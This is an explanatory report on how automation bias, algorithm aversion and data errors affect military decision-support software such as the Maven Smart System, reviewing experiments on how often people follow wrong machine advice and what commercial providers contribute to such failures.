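# Human-machine interaction failures in military decision support, and what commercial providers are responsible for

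## What are military decision-support systems, and who builds and runs them?

A military decision-support system is software that analyses information or recommends actions while formally leaving the decision to a person. Armed forces use such systems to sort drone footage, estimate how many civilians a bomb would endanger, and propose targets. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a study by the researcher Arthur Holland Michel that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) commissioned and published with its own comments, also covers their use in deciding whom to detain and for how long, and in trying to predict an adversary's next move.

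Older systems follow rules that programmers wrote, and the same input always produces the same output. Newer ones use machine learning to compare sensor data with thousands of labelled examples and return a probability. The ICRC also distinguishes descriptive outputs from prescriptive ones. A descriptive output might classify a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle. A prescriptive one might put the chance that it is an enemy tank at 85% and propose long-range artillery as the best response, which leaves the operator (the person who uses the output, from analyst to commander) much less to work out.

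An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without human intervention once somebody has activated it. The same image-recognition model could feed either kind of system. The difference is that a person using a decision-support system decides whether to attack, so the distinction weakens if that person exercises little judgement. The ICRC warns that software which merges many analytical steps into one output can reduce the human role to accepting or rejecting a finished plan. Its legal position is that people must make the judgements that the laws of war require, such as whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. They may consult software, but relying only on a single system's output is unlikely to be enough.

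### One target, from database to strike

The US military's Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to have AI sort surveillance video that analysts had no time to watch. By March 2026, every US combatant command (a headquarters that directs operations in a given region or field) used the system, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). A senior Pentagon official quoted in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September.

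The fullest account of what the software does is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. It draws on public demonstrations, interviews, press reports and unpublished company documents. These sources are good evidence of what the product can do, but much weaker evidence of how tired staff use it in a war.

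A target such as a warehouse starts as a record in an intelligence database. The record contains coordinates, a label such as "missile storage" and, if somebody has kept it well, its provenance (where the information came from, how old it is and who last checked it). Mistakes in the record carry through to every later step. According to a preliminary military assessment reported by Klare (2026) in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, this apparently happened when US forces struck a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026.

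Maven then puts the record alongside new sensor data. At Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, the system drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and CSIS's industry contacts say the number has since risen significantly. Computer-vision models search the satellite and drone imagery and draw a yellow box around anything that resembles a target. A box around a truck in the warehouse yard means that the truck's shape matches images labelled as, for example, missile launchers. The box gives no information about what is inside the building, but an operator who sees it together with the database label may well take one as confirming the other.

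The software can also rank both targets and weapons. Klare describes commanders generating lists of targets by category (radar stations, missile batteries, senior commanders) in order of strategic importance. CSIS describes an algorithm that proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons for a given strike, which the operator can compare by distance, fuel and time to strike. Shyam Sankar, technology chief of Palantir, the data company whose platform Maven runs on, denies the popular claim that AI is picking the targets, as Stan reported in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (2026). Sankar's denial and Klare's account can both be true, because an officer can choose the target from a list whose machine-generated order has already determined which targets the officer looks at first.

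The operator sees all of this on one map. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that the same work used to take eight or nine separate systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. That process was slow, but it gave several people a chance to notice something odd about a target.

Three human checks should come between the recommendation and the strike. In target vetting, analysts check whether the intelligence behind the proposed target is accurate, including whether the warehouse still stores missiles and when someone last checked. In legal review, a military lawyer advises whether the building is a lawful target and whether the likely civilian harm would be excessive. A commander then approves or refuses the strike and is accountable for the decision. The demonstrations, as CSIS describes them, skip the vetting and the legal advice.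 A user selects a detection, compares the available aircraft, orders the strike and watches the result on a sensor feed. Klare notes that officers are supposed to review every target in real operations. It is much harder to establish from outside how much of that review takes place in the software and what the reviewers see there.

The evidence on speed is better. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Stanley said the system helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran. According to Sankar, planning a day of 1,000 strikes once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. Taken literally, that cuts the planning time for each strike from about four working hours to fourteen seconds. This does not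 measure how long anyone looks at a target, because Sankar was talking about planning, and other staff may have vetted the targets beforehand. CSIS judges that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor", but it gives figures for speed and staffing, not the evidence about accuracy that this claim requires.

### Who supplies which layer

Palantir is the integrator, combining other firms' models and the military's data into one product. Its platform provides the map, the built-in workflows and the Artificial Intelligence Platform, a layer that connects language models to the rest. Palantir took over as Project Maven's main industry partner after Google withdrew in 2018 over employee protests.

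The underlying data come largely from the government's own sensors and databases. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery for the Pentagon, has been responsible for the computer-vision models and handled their production under an arrangement dating from 2022. According to Intelligence Community News' *Palantir expands Maven Smart System*, the NGA's Maven programme is also responsible for the cloud infrastructure. Amazon Web Services has been one of the programme's contractors. The military services do some of the user training themselves. Under a plan announced in March 2026, the US Army's Combined Arms Command builds Maven into its courses.

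Military staffs also help build the systems they operate. Palantir's documents describe a tool for building functions on top of language models without writing code, and another that gives users interactive assistants. Stanley told a conference in September 2026 that operational units take the process they receive and "reconstruct it" to improve it. A fault in a recommendation could therefore originate in a government database, an NGA vision model, Palantir's ranking, a commercial language model, or a tool that military staff recently built themselves.

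Supervision of Maven Smart System moved to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office in 2026. In March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the office to take over the system within 30 days. He also ordered that the system become a program of record, a formally approved programme with its own budget line, by the end of September. The Pentagon renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office in November, according to Newsroom America. The Marine Corps expanded its Maven licences on 1 October, as Vincent reported in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (2026), and NATO has been introducing the system across its commands. As a result, a single choice about a default setting or a map colour now affects a very large number of operators.

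The language model is the part of Maven that has changed supplier. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude, made by the AI company Anthropic, to classified networks, and Claude later powered Maven's language functions. These let an analyst ask questions in plain English, request possible courses of action, and look for patterns across thousands of detections. An NGA official, speaking anonymously, credited language models with a fivefold gain in targeting speed on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

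In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon wanted terms allowing "any lawful use" and designated the company a supply-chain risk. Neither restriction covered decision support in which a human approves each strike, and Claude was being used in the operations against Iran. Stanley said on 17 March, in Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026), that it would take more than a month just to begin replacing Claude.

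Maven used Anthropic's models when the war began, but it is less clear which companies' models replaced them. Scientific American reports that OpenAI announced an agreement covering classified networks within hours of the blacklisting, but that agreement doesn't show that Maven used OpenAI's models. The most direct evidence comes from Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him saying on 10 September that the Maven work had moved off Anthropic "months ago", and that Maven's users had since tried newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT as well as Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. The evidence that Maven uses Google's or Nvidia's models is weaker, because Sankar, speaking on 11 October, listed xAI, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia's open models as suppliers to the Department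 as a whole.

Operators may barely notice this kind of change. The map can look the same the next morning while the model that writes the text makes different mistakes. Michael reported that users preferred ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both, but an analyst cannot use preference or speed to judge which answers to double-check.

### Words for relying too much, and too little

Suppose the warehouse record is wrong, and the building has held food for the past six years. An officer who approves the strike commits an *error of commission*, acting on a wrong recommendation. An *error of omission* is failing to act, or to notice a problem, because the system raised no alert. For example, an analyst might overlook a camouflaged launcher two streets away, even though it is in plain view on the video, because the software drew no box around it. Both errors can come from *automation bias*,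 the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. An analyst with this bias might not open last week's photograph of the warehouse because Maven has already labelled the site.

People also make the opposite error, *algorithm aversion*, which means rejecting automated advice that is correct or more reliable than the alternative. For example, a commander who has seen the software mistake a bus for a launcher may later ignore its accurate warning that a convoy is civilian. Distrust can kill civilians too, so a general instruction to be sceptical of the software does not solve the problem.

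The aim is *calibrated reliance*, which means relying on a system as much as its accuracy in the case at hand warrants. An analyst might accept a vehicle count in open desert after a glance, but check every label by hand in a crowded city where the model does badly. To do this, the analyst has to know where the model does badly, and the people who built and tested it usually know that first.

Armed forces and companies often answer worries about these errors by pointing to a *human in the loop*, a person who must approve an action before it goes ahead, such as the officer who clicks to release the strike on the warehouse. An officer can be in the loop and still have no way to discover that the building is full of flour. The ICRC's conditions for making approval more than a "rubber stamp" include a second source to check against, an understanding of the system's limits, time to deliberate,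 and the practical freedom to disregard the output.

Officers sometimes approve a wrong recommendation even though they have the training and authority to refuse it. Why do they miss the error? And what does the company that supplied the product have to do with the failure, given that its product showed them the label, the ranking and the approve button, but not the date?

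## How does over-reliance on a machine's advice produce errors?

An officer can approve a strike on the food warehouse without being lazy or reckless. The recommendation changes what the officer looks for, and long experience of accurate software makes checking seem less worthwhile. The officer then gives too little weight to evidence against the recommendation and, after enough approvals, approves out of habit. Time pressure, workload and the number of targets can strengthen each of these effects, although experiments on pressure have given mixed results.

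### From advice to routine approval

An analyst working without software has to open recent images, read old reports and find out who last checked the site. If software has already labeled the site "missile storage", the analyst starts from an answer and may skip these steps. Mosier and colleagues, who studied airline pilots in the 1990s, traced automation bias to the use of automated cues as a mental shortcut, or a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

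Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, found that medical students were less likely to check a dangerous drug when decision-support software failed to flag it. They asked 120 Australian students to prescribe drugs for fictional patients on a simulated system. One drug on each list was dangerous for the patient, and a reference guide built into the system explained why. Without decision support, students opened the guide's page on the dangerous drug in 47.1% of cases. They opened it in 44.2% of cases when the software correctly flagged that drug, but in only 15.4% when it missed that drug and flagged a harmless one instead. Students with decision support also spent a smaller share of their time in the guide, even though the researchers had warned them that the software could be wrong and told them to believe the guide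 over it.

An analyst with forty sites to clear before a deadline has even more reason to look only where the software has drawn a box.

People are also more likely to stop monitoring a system when it is highly reliable, according to research reviewed in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*. In one experiment, participants noticed more failures when the system was less reliable, though still fewer than people who did the task by hand. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* likewise links automation bias to a model's consistently high accuracy.

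Analysts over-rely on a machine's advice partly because checking it takes time. Suppose a proper check takes ten minutes and always exposes a wrong recommendation. If one recommendation in 20 is wrong, an analyst will find an error about every three hours and twenty minutes of checking. If one in 50 is wrong, it will take over eight hours. Most checks will confirm that the software was right, so an analyst with other urgent tasks will be tempted to skip them.

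A heavy workload may also stop people from noticing that a system's accuracy has changed. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, a study in which people classified vessels with an automated aid, suggests that busy operators may fall back on their earlier judgement of an aid. The experiment did not test this, because its participants had only one task. If the suggestion is right, busy analysts using a product such as Maven could carry their trust in one company's language model over to its replacement.

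Relying more on a better aid isn't in itself a mistake. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises research in which people relied more on diagnostic aids that were more accurate, but still less than the accuracy warranted. This is compatible with the findings on monitoring, because a person can reject too much good advice overall and still miss the cases in which the advice is wrong.

Some people do look at the contrary evidence and follow the machine anyway. In the prescribing experiment, 45.9% of those who opened the page contradicting a false alert still followed the alert, though some may have misread the page. An experiment by Rosbach and colleagues (2025) gives clearer evidence, because the participants had also given their own answers without AI. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes the experiment, in which 28 pathology experts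 estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without AI advice. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, they abandoned their own assessment for the AI's. This improved the answer 29 times and made a correct answer wrong 38 times. Time pressure made these errors worse, because the experts moved closer to the wrong advice, but it did not make them more frequent.

In the warehouse case, a recent photograph of food lorries at the gate might be the contrary evidence. An analyst who already believes the label can explain the lorries as cover for missile deliveries. The ICRC notes that over-reliance is especially likely when the machine's output fits what the user expects.

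Eventually people approve the machine's recommendations routinely. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites evidence that automation bias is especially strong under time pressure, in rare or ambiguous cases, and where the interface encourages people to accept by default without giving a reason. Organisations can add to this by making disagreement more work than agreement, for example if an officer has to write a page to reject a recommendation but can approve it with a click. Jovchevski and colleagues point out that people who rarely exercise their own judgement also lose some of the skill, and then some of the confidence, they need to disagree.

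Operators may not feel uneasy when they are wrong. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes an experiment in which clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. They felt more confident and found the work easier with the AI, even in cases where they had changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

### Are busy people more biased?

Reviews of the research emphasize workload. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) lists workload, task complexity and time constraints among the conditions that affect this bias. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. But *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) also found automation bias among people doing a single task,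 typically a diagnosis that was hard to verify, which resembles a target analyst's work.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, the first analysis of the prescribing experiment's data, found that neither more complex cases nor interruptions increased automation-bias errors. A further analysis found that students who missed the dangerous drug had a lower mental load than those who caught it. These results fit poorly with the idea that people over-rely on a machine because they are overloaded. A plausible explanation is that the students who skipped the check had less to think about. If so, a lighter workload would help an analyst only if they spent the spare time checking.

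### Why a more accurate system can let more errors through

The number of wrong recommendations that get past a reviewer depends on three quantities:

**errors that pass = recommendations × system error rate × (1 − the reviewer's catch rate)**

The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer stops. The figures below are illustrative, not measurements of any military system.

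| Illustrative case | Recommendations | Wrong | Caught | Errors that pass |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Older system, attentive reviewer | 1,000 | 5% (50) | 80% | 10 |
| Better system, trusting reviewer | 1,000 | 2% (20) | 30% | 14 |
| Better system, break-even | 1,000 | 2% (20) | 50% | 10 |
| Better system, five times the volume | 5,000 | 2% (100) | 50% | 50 |

The better system makes 20 mistakes per thousand recommendations instead of 50, but 14 get through instead of 10 because the reviewer checks less carefully. The reviewer would have to catch half of the 20 mistakes to keep the number that get through at 10. If the reviewer catches fewer than half, the upgrade makes the combined result worse.

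The bottom row of the table shows the effect of processing more targets. A faster system may lead a headquarters to process 5,000 targets in the time it once needed for 1,000. At the break-even catch rate, 50 errors pass instead of 10, although the error rate per target is the same. To hold the total at 10, the reviewer would have to catch 90% of the errors, with less time for each target.

The arithmetic doesn't prove that catch rates fall this far, but it does show that a provider who quotes only the system's error rate leaves out the catch rate, which the buyer also needs and which the provider's own interface partly determines. Better models may also leave behind the errors that are hardest to see. If an upgrade removes the obvious confusions of buses with launchers, the remaining mistakes may involve trucks that look exactly like launchers, and the catch rate could fall even if the reviewer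 is just as careful.

The formula also doesn't account for good advice that the reviewer rejects. A reviewer who rejects every recommendation has a catch rate of 100% but is useless. The older system gets 950 of its 1,000 recommendations right, so a reviewer who wrongly rejects a tenth of the correct ones discards 95.

### When the reviewer and the machine use the same record

Reviewers almost never catch an error when they check a recommendation against the same faulty data that produced it. Suppose a warehouse's database entry is six years out of date and the software bases its recommendation on that entry. An officer who checks the recommendation by opening the same entry will find that the two match. Reading more carefully would not reveal the error, and neither would adding more reviewers who have only the same record.

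A reviewer who relies on the same records as the system can't catch errors that come from those records. If half of the better system's 20 errors come from shared records, a reviewer who catches 80% of the others stops eight and lets 12 through. Even a reviewer who caught all the others would let ten through. Only a separate source can reveal the errors in the shared records, such as a new image, a person who knows the building, or the date of the last real inspection. The preliminary findings on the school in Minab point to a mistaken target record, which is a reason to take this failure seriously.

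Jovchevski and colleagues would not call missing such an error automation bias, because they apply the term only if the operator had access to evidence against the recommendation. By access they mean that somebody with the right expertise, making a proper effort, could have recognised the contradiction. A file on another network that nobody could find and read in the available time does not count. They therefore also exclude errors produced by an unreasonable workload, and they argue that approving targets with no time for verification is wrongful use of the system. Most of the empirical literature instead treats workload as a cause of automation bias. The difference matters in practice because "automation bias" suggests a fault in the operator's thinking, and an investigator who uses the term too readily may never ask who set the quota or who failed to update the record.

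If checking a target against a separate source took one person 30 minutes, a figure assumed for illustration, a day's list of 1,000 targets would need 500 person-hours, or about 42 people working twelve-hour shifts. A team of 20, roughly the size of the Army's Maven cell in the exercises, could give each target a little over 14 minutes if its members worked twelve hours and did nothing else. The ICRC's commissioned study cites estimates that software could cut the work of finding and analysing a target from hours to minutes, or from minutes to seconds. Those savings leave more time for verification only if a commander reserves it. The ICRC adds that slowing down, or "tactical patience", is a recognised way to reduce civilian casualties.

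### Where the causes lie

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts the causes of over-reliance into three levels.

At the user level, over-reliance depends on a person's knowledge of the technology and their trust in it and in themselves. One example is Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance feature that requires constant supervision. Tesla's then president, Jon McNeill, wrote after a test drive in 2016 that he had become so comfortable that he drove past exits while busy with emails and calls. Many drivers also learn what such features can do by using them or from software update notes. Operators of military software that changes from one update to the next face a similar problem.

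*Technical design* covers the system's overall design, its interface and the feedback it provides. The CSET paper compares Airbus and Boeing cockpits and concludes that even highly trained pilots are susceptible to automation bias when the interface encourages it. It doesn't consider either approach free of risk.

The *organisation* contributes through training, procedures and rules about when people may overrule the machine. The paper's main comparison is between the US Army's Patriot missile system and the US Navy's Aegis, but the British Post Office provides a civilian example. Its faulty accounting software showed shortfalls at local branches, and the Post Office believed that hundreds of branch managers were thieves rather than doubt the software, which led to 736 wrongful prosecutions.

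Real cases rarely have causes at only one level. The CSET paper uses Tesla to illustrate user error, yet the American road-safety regulator whose findings it cites concluded that "Autopilot's design was not sufficient to maintain drivers' engagement." The warehouse strike could involve an analyst who assumed that the label was current, a screen that omitted its date, and a headquarters that allowed a minute for each approval. The framework is most useful as a reminder to look for causes beyond the analyst. It doesn't measure how much each level contributed, and the paper does not examine time pressure, workload or stress.

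### A mental shortcut, or misplaced trust?

Researchers disagree about what causes automation bias. Some argue that people accept the machine's answer to save the effort of searching for information. Others attribute it to overtrust, in which people believe the machine's judgement is better than their own. Skitka and colleagues (2000) favoured the first explanation because they found only a weak relationship between believing in computers' superior judgement and following their wrong advice. In their earlier work, however, such beliefs strongly predicted compliance when the contradicting information was easy to see. Effort may therefore matter more when the evidence is hard to get, and trust may matter more when it is already on the screen.

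Jovchevski and colleagues draw a moral distinction between two forms of automation bias. In *weak* automation bias, the operator never consults the accessible evidence, which the researchers regard as negligence. In *strong* automation bias, the operator has seen contrary evidence but defers to the machine anyway. The researchers think the strong form does a further kind of damage because it weakens the operator's agency, the capacity to act on one's own judgement.

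An operator may defer to a machine against their own belief, as when a radiologist who is confident that a lung nodule looks dangerous discharges the patient because the software marked it benign. Many operators are less sure than that, but one who keeps deferring after repeated errors may no longer be revising their beliefs in response to evidence. Organisations can also contribute to the problem by treating the software's output as the standard and making people defend every departure from it, which may lead operators to stop seeing themselves as legitimate decision-makers.

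The moral argument against deferring to a machine despite contrary evidence applies most directly to targeting. Requiring a person to approve a strike is meant to ensure that somebody can justify it with reasons about the particular building and people. "The system is usually right" is a reason to trust the system, but by this argument it is insufficient when there was evidence that the system was wrong in the case at hand. On this view, a death caused by such deference is morally more troubling than the same death caused by a fully autonomous system to which people had openly delegated the decision.

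Deferring to a machine can be sensible. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer does the job more safely. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that people may rightly defer to a system that reliably outperforms them on something they cannot check. A sceptic might question whether strong automation bias exists at all, since the pathologists who switched to the AI's answer may have lacked confidence in their own. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is excessive when it exceeds what the system's performance warrants, regardless of how confident people are in their own answers.

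That reply is right about trust in general but proves less about a single decision. The pathologists' switches made things worse 38 times out of 67, so switching was a poor policy on average. If only seven switches had made things worse, switching would have been a reasonable choice, but those seven experts would still have made the same error. The example of a loan officer is more convincing. The officer thinks that an applicant with irregular income is probably creditworthy, and knows that the scoring software learned from data with too few such applicants. Deferring to the software is a mistake even if the officer has little confidence in their own view, because the officer has a specific reason to distrust the software in this case.

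The loan officer's deference was a mistake because the officer had a specific reason for doubt. An analyst who deferred to a vision model would have lacked that reason if the provider knew the model confused food lorries with missile transporters but never disclosed it.

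## How often do people follow wrong advice in experiments?

People defer to unreliable machine advice in anywhere from 4% to two-thirds of trials, depending on the experiment. Much of the difference comes from what the researchers counted and whether participants had anything to check the advice against. None of these experiments involved serving military staff doing their ordinary jobs.

### Cadets and civilians identify aircraft

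*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on future officers. It compares 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. To match the cadets, the public sample included only people who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by wing taper, wingtip shape and tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they identified ten aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and parts of the picture hidden. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

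The main analysis covers AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%), and members of the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%).

These percentages understate how often people followed wrong advice, because the totals include trials in which the AI was right. If about half the advice was wrong, the cadets made 20 errors in roughly 258 opportunities (8%) and the public made 143 in roughly 796 (18%). The study's regression, a statistical model that adjusts for differences between the groups, covers only trials with wrong advice, so it gives similar rates of 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%).

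Even the higher rates include people who were already wrong before the AI agreed with them, so its advice did not add to the errors in their cases. In practice rounds, the cadets got 77% right and the public 52%, barely better than guessing. If each group's own answers were as accurate in the real rounds, wrong advice overturned about one in ten of the cadets' correct answers and one in three of the public's. This estimate is rough because the practice rounds had no time limit, but it suggests that many members of the public had little confidence in their own answers to begin with. However, the gap between the groups remained after the regression adjusted for practice scores.

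The figures for algorithm aversion need more caution. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that people discount good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. But the count appears to include everyone who received correct advice and kept their answer, even if that answer was already right. If the AI was right in half of the cadets' 516 trials, counting all 229 of these cases as rejections would mean that cadets turned down 89% of its correct advice. It is much more likely that in most of these cases the cadet's first answer was already right. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. The experiment therefore doesn't establish which error is more common, and the two groups may differ despite their nearly identical totals.

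Cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of cases when the adviser had finished testing and in 4.6% when it had not, while the public's rate hardly changed (11.7% and 11.4%). Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference to the cadets. The "extensively tested" adviser was in fact wrong just as often as the other one. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response to testing as a sign of good calibration, which it would be if the labels reflected real differences in reliability. An officer who gives weight to testing is more exposed to a provider's inflated claims about it than someone who ignores the label.

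The experiment has other limits. Fewer than half of the cadets emailed by the course director completed the survey, which took a median of 12 minutes and earned them a tiny amount of course credit. The advice was a one-line verdict, whereas a language model can generate arguments for its answer. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answer.

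The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets took it in May 2025, when AI chatbots were much more familiar. The researchers argue that recognising a wing does not depend on knowing about technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. This supports the comparison of skill better than the comparison of trust, because three years of using chatbots could change how people respond to a message from "an AI algorithm" even if it doesn't make them better at recognising aircraft.

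### A little knowledge of AI

The public's answers came from an earlier experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). Horowitz and Kahn gave the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, and scored each person on their knowledge, familiarity and experience with AI. The predicted chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20% for people at the bottom of the scale, rose to 25% for those further up, and fell to 16% for those at the top.

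Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. In their view, complete novices are wary of AI, people who know a little rely on it too much, and those who know a lot are more balanced. If so, a short introductory course could make some staff worse at judging the software's advice. The survey cannot establish that, because it compared different people at a single time and did not follow anyone as they learned.

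Switching was also not always a mistake, because much of the advice was correct. The evidence on accuracy is narrower and comes from people who had done poorly when practicing. Among them, the share of switches that corrected an error instead of introducing one rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. Few participants were experts, and only 25 of 9,016 answered both of the survey's knowledge questions correctly.

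People who did well in practice were less likely to switch after AI advice. Those with no correct practice answers switched more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score. Confidence in one's own ability protects against bad advice, but it can also lead people to dismiss good advice.

Horowitz and Kahn justified surveying the public partly by saying they had no reason to expect people who identify aircraft for a living to behave differently. Their later work with the cadets counts against this assumption and makes it risky to apply an error rate from the general public to a military headquarters.

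### When there is nothing to check

People deferred to advice far more often in a drone-strike simulation by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. They then saw one image again without its symbol and had to remember which symbol it had carried. After they answered, a robot gave a random opinion, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

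When a robot disagreed with them, people reversed their answers in 58.3% of cases in a laboratory experiment with 135 participants, and in 67.3% of cases in an online experiment with 423. Their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the laboratory and from 65.0% to 41.3% online.

Some reversals corrected a mistake, so the reversal rates are not error rates. Participants had no feedback and could not look at the symbol again, and taking a second opinion on an uncertain memory can be sensible. Those who reversed their answer were initially less confident (49 on a 100-point scale) than those who kept theirs (66).

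More worryingly, participants assumed without any evidence that the robot was competent. It had told them that it could be wrong, yet the online participants rated it as better at the task than themselves. The researchers warn that the task does not resemble real military procedures, and their participants were students and members of the public. A closer military equivalent might be an analyst who glimpsed a vehicle on a live feed and cannot replay the footage.

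Advisers can also sway cadets when there is no fact to check. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser in a command-and-control simulation. The cadets then faced an imaginary war dilemma with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. Their adviser recommended the option with the fewest deaths overall, in which all the civilians died.

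Thirty of the 62 cadets (48%) changed their answer, and the share was almost the same whether the adviser was a robot (20 of 41) or a human (10 of 21). When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians instead, 28 of those 30 changed their answer again. About half of the 30 ended with their original answer.

The dilemma had no correct answer, so this experiment measured influence rather than error. Every cadet received advice, so some might have changed their minds simply because they had to answer again. The result still matters for targeting, because a cadet who trusts their own eyes when judging a wing may be much easier to sway on whether expected civilian harm is excessive. Several cadets resisted the robot on principle, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer."

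All four studies asked people for their own answer before showing them the advice, so they measure how often people abandon a judgement they have already made. An analyst using Maven often sees the yellow box first and may never form an independent view.

### Students and pilots who hear from the machine first

Older experiments with cockpit simulators come closer to that situation. In a 1999 study described in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students fly a basic simulator. Half had a computer monitor that reported events and gave instructions. The researchers told them the monitor sometimes failed but their gauges were always right.

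Students with the monitor followed about 65% of its wrong instructions, even though the gauges contradicted them. When the monitor failed to announce an event, they missed it 41% of the time, while students without a monitor missed only 3% of the same events.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on what appears to be the same experiment, says that only one student with the monitor avoided every error of commission, and 23% followed all six wrong instructions. On average, these students underestimated the monitor's accuracy: they thought it gave the right instruction 82% of the time, when the real figure was 94%. Evidently, telling people that a system is fallible is not enough to make them check it, even when they believe the warning.

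The students with the monitor still performed better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. An organisation that looked only at the average would rightly conclude that the monitor helped, but could easily overlook that it also made people miss events that almost everybody caught without it.

Professional pilots also followed wrong advice. Aviation Today also describes simulated flights in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire alert, even though the researchers had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators of fire were available. The pilots said afterwards that an alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots explaining their decisions were also likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there.

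The percentages from these experiments measure different things, so they do not rank one group of people against another.

| Experiment | Participants | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Kahn and colleagues | Cadets; public | Switches to wrong AI advice, in all easier trials with AI advice | 3.9%; 9.0% |
| Kahn and colleagues | Cadets; public | Switches to wrong AI advice, in trials with wrong advice only (adjusted) | 8.3%; 18.2% |
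| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults | Answers changed after AI advice, right or wrong | 16–25%, by AI background |
| Holbrook and colleagues | 135 in a laboratory; 423 online | Answers reversed when a random adviser disagreed | 58.3%; 67.3% |
| Tossell and colleagues | 62 cadets | Moral judgements changed after the first advice | 48% |
| Skitka | Students with a monitor | Wrong instructions followed | 65% |
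| Skitka | Students with a monitor; without | Unannounced events missed | 41%; 3% |

### What officers say they would trust

Senior officers are hard to recruit for experiments, and the best study of them measured their attitudes. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Nearly 100 gave usable responses, according to the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*. Each officer read nine descriptions of an imaginary military AI system and rated their trust in it. The descriptions varied at random in features such as the system's precision, its purpose and the number of civilians killed.

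On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when humans and the AI shared control and 0.59 when the system was fully autonomous. It fell to 0.47 when civilian casualties were heaviest. These officers seem unlikely to defer to a machine automatically, and Lushenko presents the results as evidence against that fear.

A survey can measure which properties officers care about, but not whether they would notice that a particular recommendation was wrong. The pilots who shut down the engine also had sound views about when to trust an alert. Lushenko acknowledges that the survey did not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis.

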